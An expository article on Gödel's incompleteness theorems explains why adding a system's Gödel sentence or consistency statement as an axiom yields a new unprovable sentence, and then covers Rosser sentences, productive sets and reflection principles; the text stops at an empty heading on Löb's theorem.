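# Why adding a system's Gödel sentence as an axiom leaves a new unprovable sentence, and what this means for reasoners that trust themselves

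## How a formal system can state facts about its own proofs

Gödel's two incompleteness theorems describe limits of formal systems, which are sets of axioms with fixed rules for deriving theorems. The first theorem states that any consistent system able to do a modest amount of arithmetic has some arithmetical sentence that it can neither prove nor refute. The second states that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. The logician Kurt Gödel proved the first and sketched a proof of the second in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* (1931).

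Gödel's proof explicitly constructs a sentence that the system can neither prove nor disprove. Adding that sentence to the axioms makes it provable, but the enlarged system has an undecided sentence of its own, and repeating the step has the same result. A related limit applies to any reasoner that works from fixed axioms and tries to prove its own reasoning sound, including a computer program that must decide whether to trust a modified version of itself. The explanation starts with how a sentence about numbers can amount to a sentence about proofs.

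### Theories, consistency and soundness

A theory T is a set of axioms with rules of inference, and its theorems are the sentences the rules yield from the axioms. A program must be able to check whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. It can then check any alleged proof. It can also go through all finite strings of symbols and keep the valid proofs, so that every theorem eventually appears on its list. Logicians call a set that a program can list this way computably enumerable. Listing the theorems is weaker than deciding whether a given sentence is a theorem, because if it is not, no stage of the run shows that it will never appear.

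The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its language has symbols for zero, "the next number after" (written ′), addition and multiplication, along with the usual logical symbols. Its axioms give the basic facts about these operations and add induction: if a formula holds of 0, and holds of x′ whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. There is one induction axiom for each formula, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but checking whether a sentence is one of them is routine. Removing induction leaves a much weaker theory called Robinson arithmetic, or Q. *An Introduction to Gödel's Theorems* (Smith 2013) shows that Q cannot even prove that 0 + x = x for every x. But Q can carry out any particular finite calculation, which is enough for the first incompleteness theorem. Below, T is any theory that includes PA and has computably enumerable axioms.

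T is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Equivalently, T does not prove ⊥, a fixed absurdity such as 0 = 1, since a theory that proves one contradiction proves every sentence in its language. T is sound if all its theorems about the natural numbers are true. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can have false theorems, as an example after the second theorem shows.

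The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* lists several theories that can prove or disprove every sentence in their language, including the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, and the standard theory of the real numbers with both operations. Neither can express enough about whole numbers to support the coding described next.

### Turning proofs into numbers

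PA's sentences are about numbers, so to make them bear on proofs one has to represent proofs by numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* works through a simple scheme. Give each symbol a number: 1 for "0", 2 for "′", 5 for "=", and so on. To code a string, take the prime numbers in order and raise each to the number of the corresponding symbol. The string "0 = 0" gives the sequence 1, 5, 1, and so the code

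2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430.

Every number above 1 factors into primes in only one way, so a program can also recover an expression from its code. Given 18, it finds 2¹ × 3², reads off the exponents 1 and 2, and decodes them as "0′", the system's name for the number one. The notation ⌜φ⌝ stands for the code of the sentence φ.

A proof is a list of sentences, so it can be coded in the same way, with the codes of the sentences as the exponents. If 0 = 0 is a logical axiom, the list containing only "0 = 0" is a proof of it, and the code of that proof is 2²⁴³⁰, a number with 732 digits. To check this proof, a program divides by 2 until it reaches 1, counts 2430 divisions, factors 2430, recovers the string "0 = 0" and confirms that it is an axiom. Longer proofs are checked the same way. If a proof uses modus ponens, the rule that leads from φ and "if φ then ψ" to ψ, the program checks that the codes of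 those three sentences stand in the right arithmetical relation.

Proof-checking is therefore a calculation, and there is an arithmetical formula Prf_T(x, y) that holds exactly when x codes a proof in T of the sentence with code y. Gödel built it through 45 definitions, starting from divisibility and primality, each mechanically checkable. T proves Prf_T(n, ⌜φ⌝) if the number n codes a proof of φ, and proves its negation otherwise.

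The 46th definition on Gödel's list is provability itself:

Prov_T(y) means: there is some x such that Prf_T(x, y).

He remarked that this was the only notion on the list that one could not claim to be mechanically decidable. If a sentence has a proof, listing T's proofs will eventually produce it, and T can confirm it. But T has no general method for establishing that a sentence has no proof.

### What T can prove about Prov_T

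The second theorem requires proving some statements about provability in T, and three facts about Prov_T are enough for this. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave an early version of these facts in 1939, and Martin Löb simplified it in 1955. T ⊢ φ means "T proves φ", and □φ stands for Prov_T(⌜φ⌝).

- **D1.** If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. When T proves a sentence, T also proves that the sentence is provable.
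- **D2.** T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). T proves that if an implication and its first part are provable, so is its second part.
- **D3.** T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. T proves that if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable.

D1 holds because any proof of φ has some code n, and T can prove that n is the code of a proof of φ, and therefore that a proof exists. D2 holds because a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of ψ when ψ is added as the last line, and PA can describe this operation on codes. Proving D3 amounts to carrying out the argument for D1 inside T, and is the most laborious of the three. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, puts its length at about a dozen pages.

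The list does not include □φ → φ, the principle that what T proves is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove that implication only for sentences φ that it already proves.

### A sentence equivalent to its own unprovability

The next ingredient is the diagonal lemma. For any formula A(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that

T ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* gives the full proof. It relies on the fact that arithmetic can describe substituting a number into a formula, because this operation is mechanical. Let sub(m, n) be the code of the sentence formed by putting the number n in place of the variable in the formula with code m. Let B(x) be the formula "A holds of sub(x, x)", and let k be its code. Let D be the sentence B(k).

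Written out, D is "A holds of sub(k, k)". Here sub(k, k) is the code of what results from putting k into B, the formula with code k. The result is B(k), which is D. T can do this calculation, so it proves that D holds if and only if A holds of ⌜D⌝. The construction is not circular, because D contains the smaller number k and a description of a calculation that leads from k to the code of D, rather than the code itself.

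Taking "not provable in T" for A gives the Gödel sentence G_T:

T ⊢ G_T ↔ ¬Prov_T(⌜G_T⌝).

People often gloss G_T as "I am not provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution because the lemma guarantees only that the two sides of the equivalence have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning. Smith is a little more willing to accept the gloss. He says that G_T is strictly a statement about numbers, but anyone who knows the coding can see from its construction that it is true just when it is unprovable. Nothing below depends on who is right, since the proofs use only the equivalence.

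The first incompleteness theorem now follows. Suppose T ⊢ G_T. Then T ⊢ Prov_T(⌜G_T⌝) by D1, and T ⊢ ¬Prov_T(⌜G_T⌝) by the equivalence, so T is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G_T.

Showing that T does not refute G_T takes a stronger assumption. Suppose T is consistent and T ⊢ ¬G_T. Then T proves that some number codes a proof of G_T. Since T is consistent, it does not also prove G_T, so in fact no number codes such a proof, and T can verify this case by case: 0 does not, 1 does not, 2 does not, and so on for each number separately. T is then in the odd position of proving that a number of a certain kind exists while ruling out every particular candidate. That is not a contradiction, because no single finite derivation combines all the cases. Gödel excluded it by assuming that T is ω-consistent, meaning that T never does this for any property. It is enough to assume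 it for mechanically checkable properties, a condition called 1-consistency, and every sound theory satisfies it. (J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence in 1936 for which plain consistency is enough in both directions.)

"Unprovable" here means unprovable in T. Some other theory will prove G_T, if only because one can take G_T as an axiom.

### Sentences that a computation can refute

G_T is equivalent to "for every x, x does not code a proof of G_T". Logicians call sentences of the form "every number passes a certain mechanical check" Π1 sentences. In the exact definition, any "all" or "some" after the opening "for every x" must range only over numbers up to a stated bound, so that a finite calculation settles whether a given x passes. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a Π1 sentence because each even number has only finitely many pairs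 of smaller primes to try.

If a Π1 sentence is false, then some number n fails the check. The failed check is a finite calculation, so T can prove that n fails, and so prove the sentence's negation. Even Q can do this, so, as Smith points out, any Π1 sentence consistent with Q is true.

A consistent T therefore proves no false Π1 sentence, because it would also refute that sentence. A true Π1 sentence is not guaranteed a proof in T, since no finite number of passed checks establishes that all numbers pass.

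### Why T cannot prove its own consistency

T's consistency can be expressed as a Π1 sentence, Con(T). This sentence is ¬Prov_T(⌜⊥⌝), which means that no number codes a proof of ⊥ in T. The second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T).

The idea is that the argument for the first theorem, "if T is consistent, then T does not prove G_T", is elementary enough for T to carry out. With the three conditions it is short. Writing G for G_T:

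1. T ⊢ G → (□G → ⊥), which is one direction of the equivalence that defines G.
2. T ⊢ □(G → (□G → ⊥)), by D1.
3. T ⊢ □G → (□□G → □⊥), by D2, used twice.
4. T ⊢ □G → □□G, by D3.
5. T ⊢ □G → □⊥, from lines 3 and 4.
6. T ⊢ ¬□⊥ → ¬□G, which is line 5 turned round.

Since ¬□⊥ is Con(T), and T proves that ¬□G_T is equivalent to G_T, line 6 gives T ⊢ Con(T) → G_T. If T proved Con(T), it would also prove G_T, which only an inconsistent T can do.

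The converse is easier. Everything follows from a contradiction, so T ⊢ ⊥ → G_T. By D1 and D2, T ⊢ □⊥ → □G_T. The contrapositive is ¬□G_T → ¬□⊥, which gives T ⊢ G_T → Con(T).

T proves that its Gödel sentence, G_T, is equivalent to Con(T), the statement that T is consistent. Adding either one to T as an axiom therefore yields the same theorems.

*The Unprovability of Consistency* points out that an inconsistent theory proves its own consistency, along with everything else. Such a proof would therefore be no evidence of consistency, and in this respect a theory loses little by being unable to give one. The more serious consequence is that if T cannot prove Con(T), no part of T can prove it either. Hilbert had hoped to secure strong theories of mathematics by proving their consistency in a much weaker one. Gödel wrote in 1931 that his result did not contradict Hilbert's standpoint, since there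 might be elementary proofs that the systems he had studied could not express.

The second theorem is also more sensitive to wording than the first. It applies to consistency statements built from a formula that meets D1 to D3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an artificial substitute for Prov_T that holds of exactly the same sentences if T is consistent. But T proves the "consistency" statement built from this substitute. The formula therefore has to reflect what provability is, as well as pick out the right sentences.

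The theorem also gives the promised example of a theory that is consistent but not sound. If PA is consistent, then adding the axiom ¬Con(PA) produces no contradiction, because a contradiction would mean that PA proves Con(PA), which the theorem rules out. But the new axiom is false, so the resulting theory is not sound. It proves that some number codes a proof of ⊥ in PA, and it also proves, for each particular number, that the number does not code such a proof. Consistency prevents a theory from proving false Π1 sentences, but not from proving false claims that a number with some property exists.

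### What the truth of G_T rests on

Logicians usually describe G_T as true but unprovable. G_T is a Π1 sentence, so if it were false, some number would be a counterexample, and that number would code a proof of G_T in T. A consistent theory does not prove its own Gödel sentence, so if T is consistent, G_T is true.

This argument has one substantial premise, that T is consistent, which T does not prove. T can carry out the rest of the reasoning, because it proves Con(T) → G_T. A person who judges G_T true has therefore assumed T's consistency from outside T, rather than made an inference that T cannot make. The University of Birmingham's *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* raises this point against the popular claim that seeing the truth of G_T makes people cleverer than T, and it identifies consistency as the hardest of the hypotheses to know.

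The assumption of consistency seems safe for PA to most mathematicians, who take its axioms to be plainly true of the natural numbers. There may be no such grounds for assuming that an arbitrary T is consistent. If T is inconsistent, it proves G_T, so G_T is false rather than true.

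## Why the extended system has an unprovable sentence of its own

Adding an unprovable truth to a theory as an axiom makes it provable. Let T be a sound theory, and let T₁ be T + G_T, which is T with its Gödel sentence G_T added as an axiom. T₁ proves G_T in one line, by stating the axiom. It proves more than T does, and its theorems are still true. But T₁ has its own Gödel sentence, G_T₁, which it cannot prove.

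### What a new axiom changes

Start with the program that checks proofs in T. To check proofs in T₁, it needs one extra line, which accepts G_T as an axiom. More lists of sentences now count as proofs, so the formula Prf_T₁(x, y), which describes the new checker, holds of more pairs of numbers than Prf_T(x, y) does. Prov_T₁ therefore differs from Prov_T. The diagonal lemma takes a formula and returns a sentence, and from the new formula it returns a new sentence:

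T₁ ⊢ G_T₁ ↔ ¬Prov_T₁(⌜G_T₁⌝).

The proof of the first theorem works for T₁ exactly as it did for T, so T₁, if consistent, does not prove G_T₁.

G_T remains true even though T₁ proves it. G_T is still equivalent to its own unprovability in T, and the one-line proof in T₁ uses an axiom that T lacks, so it is not a proof in T. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses the subscript in G_T because the Gödel sentence varies from one system to another.

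Smith (2011), in *Gödel Without (Too Many) Tears*, adds that any sentence T₁ leaves undecided was already undecided in T, because T₁ proves everything that T proves. T therefore left both G_T and G_T₁ undecided, and adding G_T as an axiom did not settle G_T₁.

It is possible to work out what G_T₁ amounts to. T₁ proves a sentence φ exactly when T proves G_T → φ, because any use of the extra axiom can become a hypothesis. In particular, T₁ proves a contradiction exactly when T proves ¬G_T. Since a theory's Gödel sentence is equivalent to its consistency statement, this gives:

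- G_T is equivalent to "T does not prove G_T".
- G_T₁ is equivalent to "T does not refute G_T".

These are the two halves of the first incompleteness theorem for T. T₁ in effect has the consistency of T as an axiom, but that is enough to prove only the first half.

### The chain that starts from PA

G_T and Con(T) are interchangeable as axioms, so we can build the same chain from consistency statements, which are easier to read. Let PA₀ be PA, PA₁ be PA + Con(PA), and PA₂ be PA + Con(PA₁).

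The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the chain using programs in *What Alan T. did for his PhD*. Let M₀ be a program that searches all the proofs in PA and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. M₀ runs forever if and only if PA is consistent, so PA cannot prove that M₀ runs forever. PA₁ can, because its new axiom, Con(PA), is equivalent to that statement. Now let M₁ be the same program with Con(PA) added to its list of acceptable axioms, so that it searches the proofs in PA₁. PA₁ cannot prove that M₁ runs forever. PA₂ can, but it cannot prove that M₂, which searches the proofs in PA₂, runs forever.

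| Theory | Proves that M₀ never halts | Proves that M₁ never halts | Proves that M₂ never halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | No | No | No |
| PA₁ = PA + Con(PA) | Yes | No | No |
| PA₂ = PA + Con(PA₁) | Yes | Yes | No |

PA₂ settles whether M₀ halts, as well as whether M₁ does, because every proof in PA is also a proof in PA₁, so if M₀ ever halted, M₁ would too. The reverse does not hold in general, since M₁ would halt and M₀ would not if PA were consistent but proved the false sentence ¬Con(PA). Hardly any mathematician expects this, but PA₁ adds only the consistency of PA to PA's axioms, which is not enough to rule it out.

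A reader of Aaronson's post objected that a proof could never need an axiom stating that earlier axioms are consistent, because the proof could use the earlier axioms directly. Aaronson answered that adding Con(F) makes no new sentence true but does make new sentences provable. For example, the statement that M₀ runs forever, which appears to be about a single program, is provable in PA₁ but not in PA.

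Each new gap has the same simple remedy as the last. Walsh (2021), in *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories*, describes this remedy as a principled way to extend any theory whose axioms one endorses, and one that can be repeated indefinitely.

### Which conditions survive the addition

The first incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent theory that has computably enumerable axioms and includes enough arithmetic. The cycle of adding a Gödel sentence and getting a new one can end only if an added sentence destroys one of these properties.

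If a program lists T's axioms, the same program with one more line lists the axioms of T₁, which is T with its Gödel sentence added. MIT's *First Incompleteness Theorem* states the theorem for axioms that a program can list, and uses a result of William Craig to get from there to axioms that a program can recognise. Craig's method replaces the nth axiom on the list, A, with "A and A and … and A", where A appears n times. The new axioms have the same consequences as the old ones. To check whether a sentence is one of the new axioms, a program counts the repetitions, runs the list as far as the nth entry, and compares that entry with the repeated sentence.

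T₁ also contains enough arithmetic for the incompleteness theorem to apply, since it proves everything T proves. The minimum is Robinson arithmetic, Q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory need not be about numbers to meet this requirement, as long as numbers can be defined in its language and it proves translations of Q's axioms. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, meets it. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, but it too cannot prove some arithmetical truths.

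The argument also requires T₁ to be consistent. If T is sound, G_T is true, so T₁ has only true axioms and is therefore sound and consistent. The same argument then applies to T₁ and to every later system extended in this way.

The argument doesn't need T to be sound, because 1-consistency also carries over from T to T + G_T. A 1-consistent theory proves no false sentence of the form "some number passes this mechanical check". Suppose T + G_T proved a false sentence σ of this form. Then T would prove "either G_T is false or σ". Both parts of that sentence are false, so the whole is false. The whole can also be written in this form, because both parts can, so T would not be 1-consistent.

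A consistent theory can become inconsistent when its own consistency statement is added as an axiom. Let N be PA + ¬Con(PA), the theory from the previous section that is consistent but not sound. N's extra axiom is the statement that some number codes a proof of ⊥ in PA. Any proof in PA is also a proof in N, and N can prove this, so N proves that some number codes a proof of ⊥ in N, which is ¬Con(N). Adding Con(N) to N therefore gives a contradiction.

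Assuming PA is consistent, N is too, so Con(N) is true. Adding Con(N) to N still makes N inconsistent, because it conflicts with a false axiom already in N. Adding a theory's consistency statement is therefore safe only for someone with reason to think the theory is more than consistent.

### Adding the negation, and Rosser's sentence

If adding G_T leads to another unprovable sentence, one might try adding ¬G_T instead. T + ¬G_T is consistent because T does not prove G_T. It has the same theorems as T + ¬Con(T) because T proves that G_T and Con(T) are equivalent.

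This theory refutes its own Gödel sentence, even though the sentence is true. *T + ~Con(T) Refutes Its Goedel Sentence* (Heck, 2013) shows that the reasoning about N works for any sufficiently strong T. T + ¬Con(T) proves its own inconsistency, and since its Gödel sentence is equivalent to its consistency, it refutes that sentence. This is compatible with Gödel's proof, which rules out a refutation only for 1-consistent theories, because T + ¬Con(T) is not 1-consistent.

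Heck's note came out of a discussion on a mailing list for logicians, where one member had asked for a sentence that PA + ¬Con(PA) leaves undecided. Arnon (2013), in *Is PA + ~Con(PA) a complete theory?*, pointed out that the theory cannot prove its Gödel sentence, because it would then prove its own consistency. But the theory does refute its Gödel sentence, so that sentence is not undecided, and the example has to be the sentence that Rosser found in 1936.

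Rosser's idea was to compare a proof of a sentence with proofs of its negation. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence R_T for which T proves the following equivalence:

R_T ↔ for every number that codes a proof of R_T in T, some smaller number codes a proof of ¬R_T in T.

Suppose T is consistent and proves R_T, and let n be the code of a proof of R_T. Since T is consistent, it has no proof of ¬R_T, so no number below n codes one. T proves this case by case, because there are only finitely many numbers below n. T also proves that n codes a proof of R_T. By the equivalence, T therefore proves ¬R_T, which contradicts its consistency.

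Now suppose T is consistent and proves ¬R_T, and let n be the code of that proof. Since T is consistent, it has no proof of R_T, so no number up to n codes one. T proves this too, so it proves that any number coding a proof of R_T is larger than n. T also proves that n codes a proof of ¬R_T, so it proves that every proof of R_T has a proof of ¬R_T with a smaller code. By the equivalence, T then proves R_T, so it again proves both a sentence and its negation.

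Both halves require checking only finitely many numbers. The bound n rules out the case that Gödel needed a stronger assumption to exclude, so consistency is enough.

So N, despite its false axiom, has an undecided sentence R_N. Adding either R_N or its negation to N's axioms produces no contradiction, and the resulting theory has a Rosser sentence of its own. The process can therefore start from any consistent theory, provided that each step adds the Rosser sentence. Adding the Gödel sentence instead can fail at the first step, as it does with N.

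### An axiom that covers the extended theory

Con(PA) falls short because it is about PA, and the theory that results from adding it is PA + Con(PA). One might instead look for an axiom that covers the theory it produces. The diagonal lemma supplies one. There is an arithmetical formula that holds of a sentence's code when adding that sentence to PA gives a consistent theory. Applying the lemma to this formula yields a sentence S such that

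PA ⊢ S ↔ Con(PA + S).

Let U be PA + S. U has S as an axiom and proves the equivalence, so U proves Con(U). U also has a computable list of axioms and includes PA, so by the second incompleteness theorem U is inconsistent.

PA + S looks much like PA + Con(PA), since each adds one sentence about consistency to a theory that most mathematicians trust. But Con(PA) is about the axioms of PA, which were fixed before Con(PA) was stated, and it is true if those axioms are consistent. S is about a list of axioms that includes S itself, so its truth depends on what follows from it. Because PA + S is inconsistent, PA refutes S, and S is therefore false.

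### Adding all the finite stages at once

One can also add all the consistency statements at once. Let PA_ω be PA with the axioms Con(PA₀), Con(PA₁), Con(PA₂) and so on. No finite number of steps reaches this theory, but a short program can list its axioms. At each stage, the program writes out the consistency statement for the current axioms, adds it to them, and moves on to the next stage.

PA_ω is consistent if all the finite stages are. Proofs are finite, so a proof of a contradiction in PA_ω would use only finitely many of the new axioms and would already be a proof in some PA_n. PA_ω is also sound if PA is. The conditions of Gödel's theorem all hold, so PA_ω has a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove.

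For each number n, PA_ω proves that PA_n is consistent, but it does not prove the single sentence "for every n, PA_n is consistent". That sentence is equivalent to Con(PA_ω), because any contradiction in PA_ω would already appear at some finite stage. One can add that sentence as an axiom too, which continues the sequence past the finite stages.

Adding an infinite list of axioms also raises the question of how to describe them. PA has a standard description of its axioms, but an arbitrary theory has none, as the logician Torkel Franzen points out in *Godel ad infinitum* (2000). Two programs can list the same axioms yet lead to consistency statements that the theory cannot prove equivalent. PA_ω is still incomplete, because Gödel's argument applies to each such program. The choice of program becomes important in the stages after PA_ω, where different programs can lead to theories of very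 different strength.

### A function from lists of truths to missing truths

All these cases follow a pattern that the logician Emil Post (1944) described in *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems* without using PA or any other particular theory. Post considered programs that generate positive integers. All such programs can be put in a numbered list, B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, and each program B and positive integer n give a statement of the form "B does not generate n". If the statement is false, running B will eventually show this by producing n, but if it is true, the run continues without producing n.

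Let F be any program that lists only true statements of this form. Let S be a program that runs F and generates the number n exactly when F lists "Bₙ does not generate n". S is itself one of the programs on the numbered list, say B_v. If S generated v, F would have listed "B_v does not generate v", which would be false because B_v is S. F lists only true statements, so S does not generate v. "B_v does not generate v" is therefore true, but F never lists it, because S would then generate v.

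The number v can be computed from F's code, so a mechanical procedure can find a truth missing from any list of such truths. One can add the missing statement to the list and apply the construction again. As Post observed, using a program to automate this repetition still leaves truths out. Everything the program ever adds forms one more computable list, and the construction finds a truth missing from that list as well.

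Logicians now express this by calling the set of such truths productive. Dartmouth's *Math 29* (2022) defines a set P as productive if some computable function maps any program that lists only members of P to a member of P that the program does not list. MathWorld's *Creative Set* notes that the set of all true arithmetical sentences is productive. The function can be Gödel's construction, which takes a program that lists arithmetical sentences, adds those sentences to PA as axioms, writes out the provability predicate of the resulting theory T, and applies the diagonal lemma to produce the Gödel sentence G_T. If all the listed sentences are true, T is sound, so G_T is true and is not on the list.

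The function never checks whether the sentences it receives are true. Given an inconsistent list, it still returns a Gödel sentence, but a false one. Post concluded from his result that mathematical thinking "is, and must remain, essentially creative", but finding the missing truth takes no creativity, since a program can do it. No program can tell in general which lists contain only truths, as Post noted, but his argument does not show that people have a general method for this either.

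### Why no choice of axioms would work better

Many incomplete theories are easy to complete. Deleting an axiom from a complete theory usually makes it incomplete, and restoring the axiom makes the theory complete again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls theories that include Q "essentially incomplete" because no consistent extension with computable axioms is complete. Smith prefers to call the first theorem an incompletability theorem.

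Smith also gives an argument for this that does not use a Gödel sentence. Suppose a consistent theory T had computable axioms, included enough arithmetic and was complete, meaning that it proved or refuted every sentence in its language. We could then test mechanically whether a sentence φ is a theorem by listing everything T proves until φ or ¬φ appears. One of them must appear because T is complete.

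Let φ₀(x), φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on be a list of all of T's formulas with one free variable, and let D be the set of numbers n such that T proves ¬φₙ(n). A mechanical test for theorems gives a mechanical test for membership in D. A theory with enough arithmetic can reproduce the results of any such test, so there is a formula φ_d(x) on the list such that T proves φ_d(n) when n is in D and ¬φ_d(n) when it is not.

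Take n to be d. If d is in D, T proves φ_d(d), and by the definition of D it also proves ¬φ_d(d), so T is inconsistent. If d is not in D, T proves ¬φ_d(d), so d is in D by definition. Both cases are impossible, so there is no such theory.

This argument does not depend on which particular axioms T has or how anyone arrived at them. Adding more cleverly chosen axioms than Gödel sentences may settle more questions that interest mathematicians, but it cannot settle every question.

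### What giving up a condition costs

A theory that lacks one of the three properties can be complete. Inconsistency is the least useful way to get completeness, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence and its negation.

If we drop the requirement that the axioms be computable, we can use true arithmetic, the theory whose axioms are all the true sentences in PA's language. It is sound, and it is complete because for every sentence, either it or its negation is true. But the set of true sentences is productive, so no program can list exactly these axioms. There is also no general way to check even a one-line proof, since that requires checking whether the line is an axiom.

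Gödel's construction also fails for true arithmetic, because no arithmetical formula can serve as its provability predicate. A sentence is provable in true arithmetic exactly when it is true, and Alfred Tarski showed that no arithmetical formula defines truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches the reason. If a formula Tr(x) defined truth, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence L equivalent to ¬Tr(⌜L⌝), and L would be true exactly when it was not true.

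We can also build a complete and consistent theory from PA by going through all the sentences in order and adding each one that is consistent with the theory so far. But each step requires knowing whether some theory is consistent, and no program can decide that in general.

The other option is to use less arithmetic. Presburger arithmetic, named after Mojżesz Presburger, who proved it complete in 1929, deals with the natural numbers under addition alone. A program can decide any sentence in its language. Thoralf Skolem proved a similar result in 1930 for the positive integers under multiplication alone. The two operations together make it possible to code proofs.

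Presburger arithmetic can express less than PA. In its language, "x is even" can be written as "for some y, x = y + y", but no formula means "x is prime", so one cannot even state Goldbach's conjecture, let alone a claim about the codes of proofs. The theory is complete partly because its language cannot express the sentences that PA can neither prove nor disprove. The logician Dan Willard has constructed weak theories between Presburger arithmetic and PA that can prove a version of their own consistency.

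## Why a system cannot assert that whatever it proves is true

Each axiom added in the chain PA, PA₁, PA₂ and so on states only that an earlier theory is consistent. People who accept PA's axioms usually believe something stronger, that everything PA proves is true. Logicians call statements of this kind reflection principles. Adding them to PA as axioms produces a much stronger theory than adding consistency statements does, but Löb's theorem, published in 1955, implies that no consistent theory can prove them about itself.

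### From consistency to reflection

No arithmetical sentence expresses "everything T proves is true", because no arithmetical formula defines truth. A reflection principle is therefore a scheme, a list with one axiom for each sentence or formula. Kolmakov and Beklemishev (2018), in *Axiomatizing provable n-provability*, define the two standard schemes, which extend the consistency statement as follows:

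- Consistency, Con(T), is the single sentence ¬□⊥.
- Local reflection, Rfn(T), consists of □φ → φ for every sentence φ.
- Uniform reflection, RFN(T), consists of "for every x, □φ(x) → φ(x)" for every formula φ(x). Here □φ(x) means that T proves the sentence that results from putting the numeral for x into φ.

Con(T) is the instance of local reflection for a contradiction, since □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥. Con(T) also implies the instance for every Π1 sentence, because a consistent theory proves no false Π1 sentence.

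For other sentences, local reflection goes beyond Con(T). Taking □⊥ for φ gives □□⊥ → □⊥. Together with ¬□⊥, this yields ¬□□⊥, which means T does not prove its own inconsistency. When T is PA, ¬□□⊥ is equivalent to Con(PA₁). The instance for □□⊥ then gives Con(PA₂), and so on. Local reflection for PA therefore implies the consistency of every finite stage in the chain.

No single sentence σ can replace the whole scheme. Suppose T + σ proved every instance of local reflection for T. One of these is □¬σ → ¬σ. Since T + σ also proves σ, it would prove ¬□¬σ, which states that T + σ is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, T + σ would then be inconsistent. Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy proved a more general version of this result in 1968.

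### What uniform reflection adds

A theorem that Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 shows the difference between local and uniform reflection. It concerns sequences that start with a number written in powers of 2, with any exponents also in powers of 2. For example, 4 is written as 2². Replacing every 2 with 3 gives 3³ = 27, and subtracting 1 gives 26. In powers of 3, 26 is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2. Replacing the base 3 with 4 and subtracting 1 gives 41. The process continues with base 5, 6 and so on. Goodstein's theorem states that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number. From 3, it runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. From 4, the number of steps has more than 121 million digits.

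The usual proof uses ordinals, which continue the natural numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal is ω, and sums, products and powers of ω come after it. Replacing the base with ω turns 4 into ω^ω, 26 into ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, and 41 into ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, but subtracting 1 lowers it. Every descending sequence of ordinals ends, so the sequence of numbers reaches 0. All the ordinals in this proof are below ε₀, the first ordinal after ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

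PA proves each case of Goodstein's theorem. For any starting number, the sequence reaches 0 after finitely many steps, and PA can reproduce that calculation. PA also has much shorter proofs, because it can carry out the ordinal argument up to any fixed ordinal below ε₀. It can prove that it has such a proof for every starting number. But Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA doesn't prove the general theorem.

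One explanation is that the sequences take too long to reach 0. A program can compute the number of steps from n to 0 by running the sequence. For any computable function that PA can prove is defined for all inputs, this number exceeds the function's value at n once n is large enough.

Adding true Π1 sentences to PA is not enough to prove Goodstein's theorem. Suppose it were. The proof would use only finitely many of the new axioms, which we can combine into one true Π1 sentence π. PA would then prove that, for every n, either the Goodstein sequence from n reaches 0 or π has a counterexample. A program could run the sequence from n while searching for a counterexample to π, and stop when the sequence reaches 0 or it finds a counterexample. PA would prove that this program stops for every n. But π is true, so the program stops only when the sequence reaches 0, and PA cannot prove that a program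 that runs this long always stops.

This rules out every consistency statement and local reflection too. If PA proves a sentence φ, it also proves □φ → φ. If PA does not prove φ, then ¬□φ is a true Π1 sentence that implies □φ → φ. Kolmakov and Beklemishev use a formal version of this argument to show that every instance of local reflection for a theory follows from that theory together with the true Π1 sentences. Local reflection for PA therefore does not prove Goodstein's theorem.

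Adding uniform reflection to PA lets us prove that the sequence from every x reaches 0. Let G(x) be "the sequence from x reaches 0". PA proves "for every x, □G(x)", and uniform reflection adds "for every x, □G(x) → G(x)". Together they give "for every x, G(x)". Local reflection only adds a separate axiom □G(n) → G(n) for each number n, and a proof can use only finitely many of these, which don't cover all n.

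| Addition to PA | Proves Con(PA₁) | Proves Goodstein's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Con(PA) | No | No |
| Local reflection for PA | Yes | No |
| Uniform reflection for PA | Yes | Yes |

Uniform reflection is needed here only for formulas of the form "some number passes this mechanical check". Kolmakov and Beklemishev note that this restricted scheme is equivalent to 1-consistency. So PA plus the statement that PA is 1-consistent proves Goodstein's theorem, although PA + Con(PA) does not.

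Kreisel and Lévy also showed that adding full uniform reflection for PA to PA gives the same theorems as adding transfinite induction up to ε₀, a scheme that does not mention proofs. It states that if a formula holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ordinals, then it holds of every ordinal below ε₀. PA can express this because a program can code these ordinals as numbers. PA proves induction up to each ordinal below ε₀, and proves that it can do so for all of them, so uniform reflection gives induction up to ε₀. The converse is proved by rewriting each proof in PA as an infinitely branching proof whose height is an ordinal below ε₀, then showing by induction on the height that its conclusion is true. A mathematician who accepts induction up to ε₀ can therefore prove each instance of uniform reflection for PA.

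### Löb's theorem

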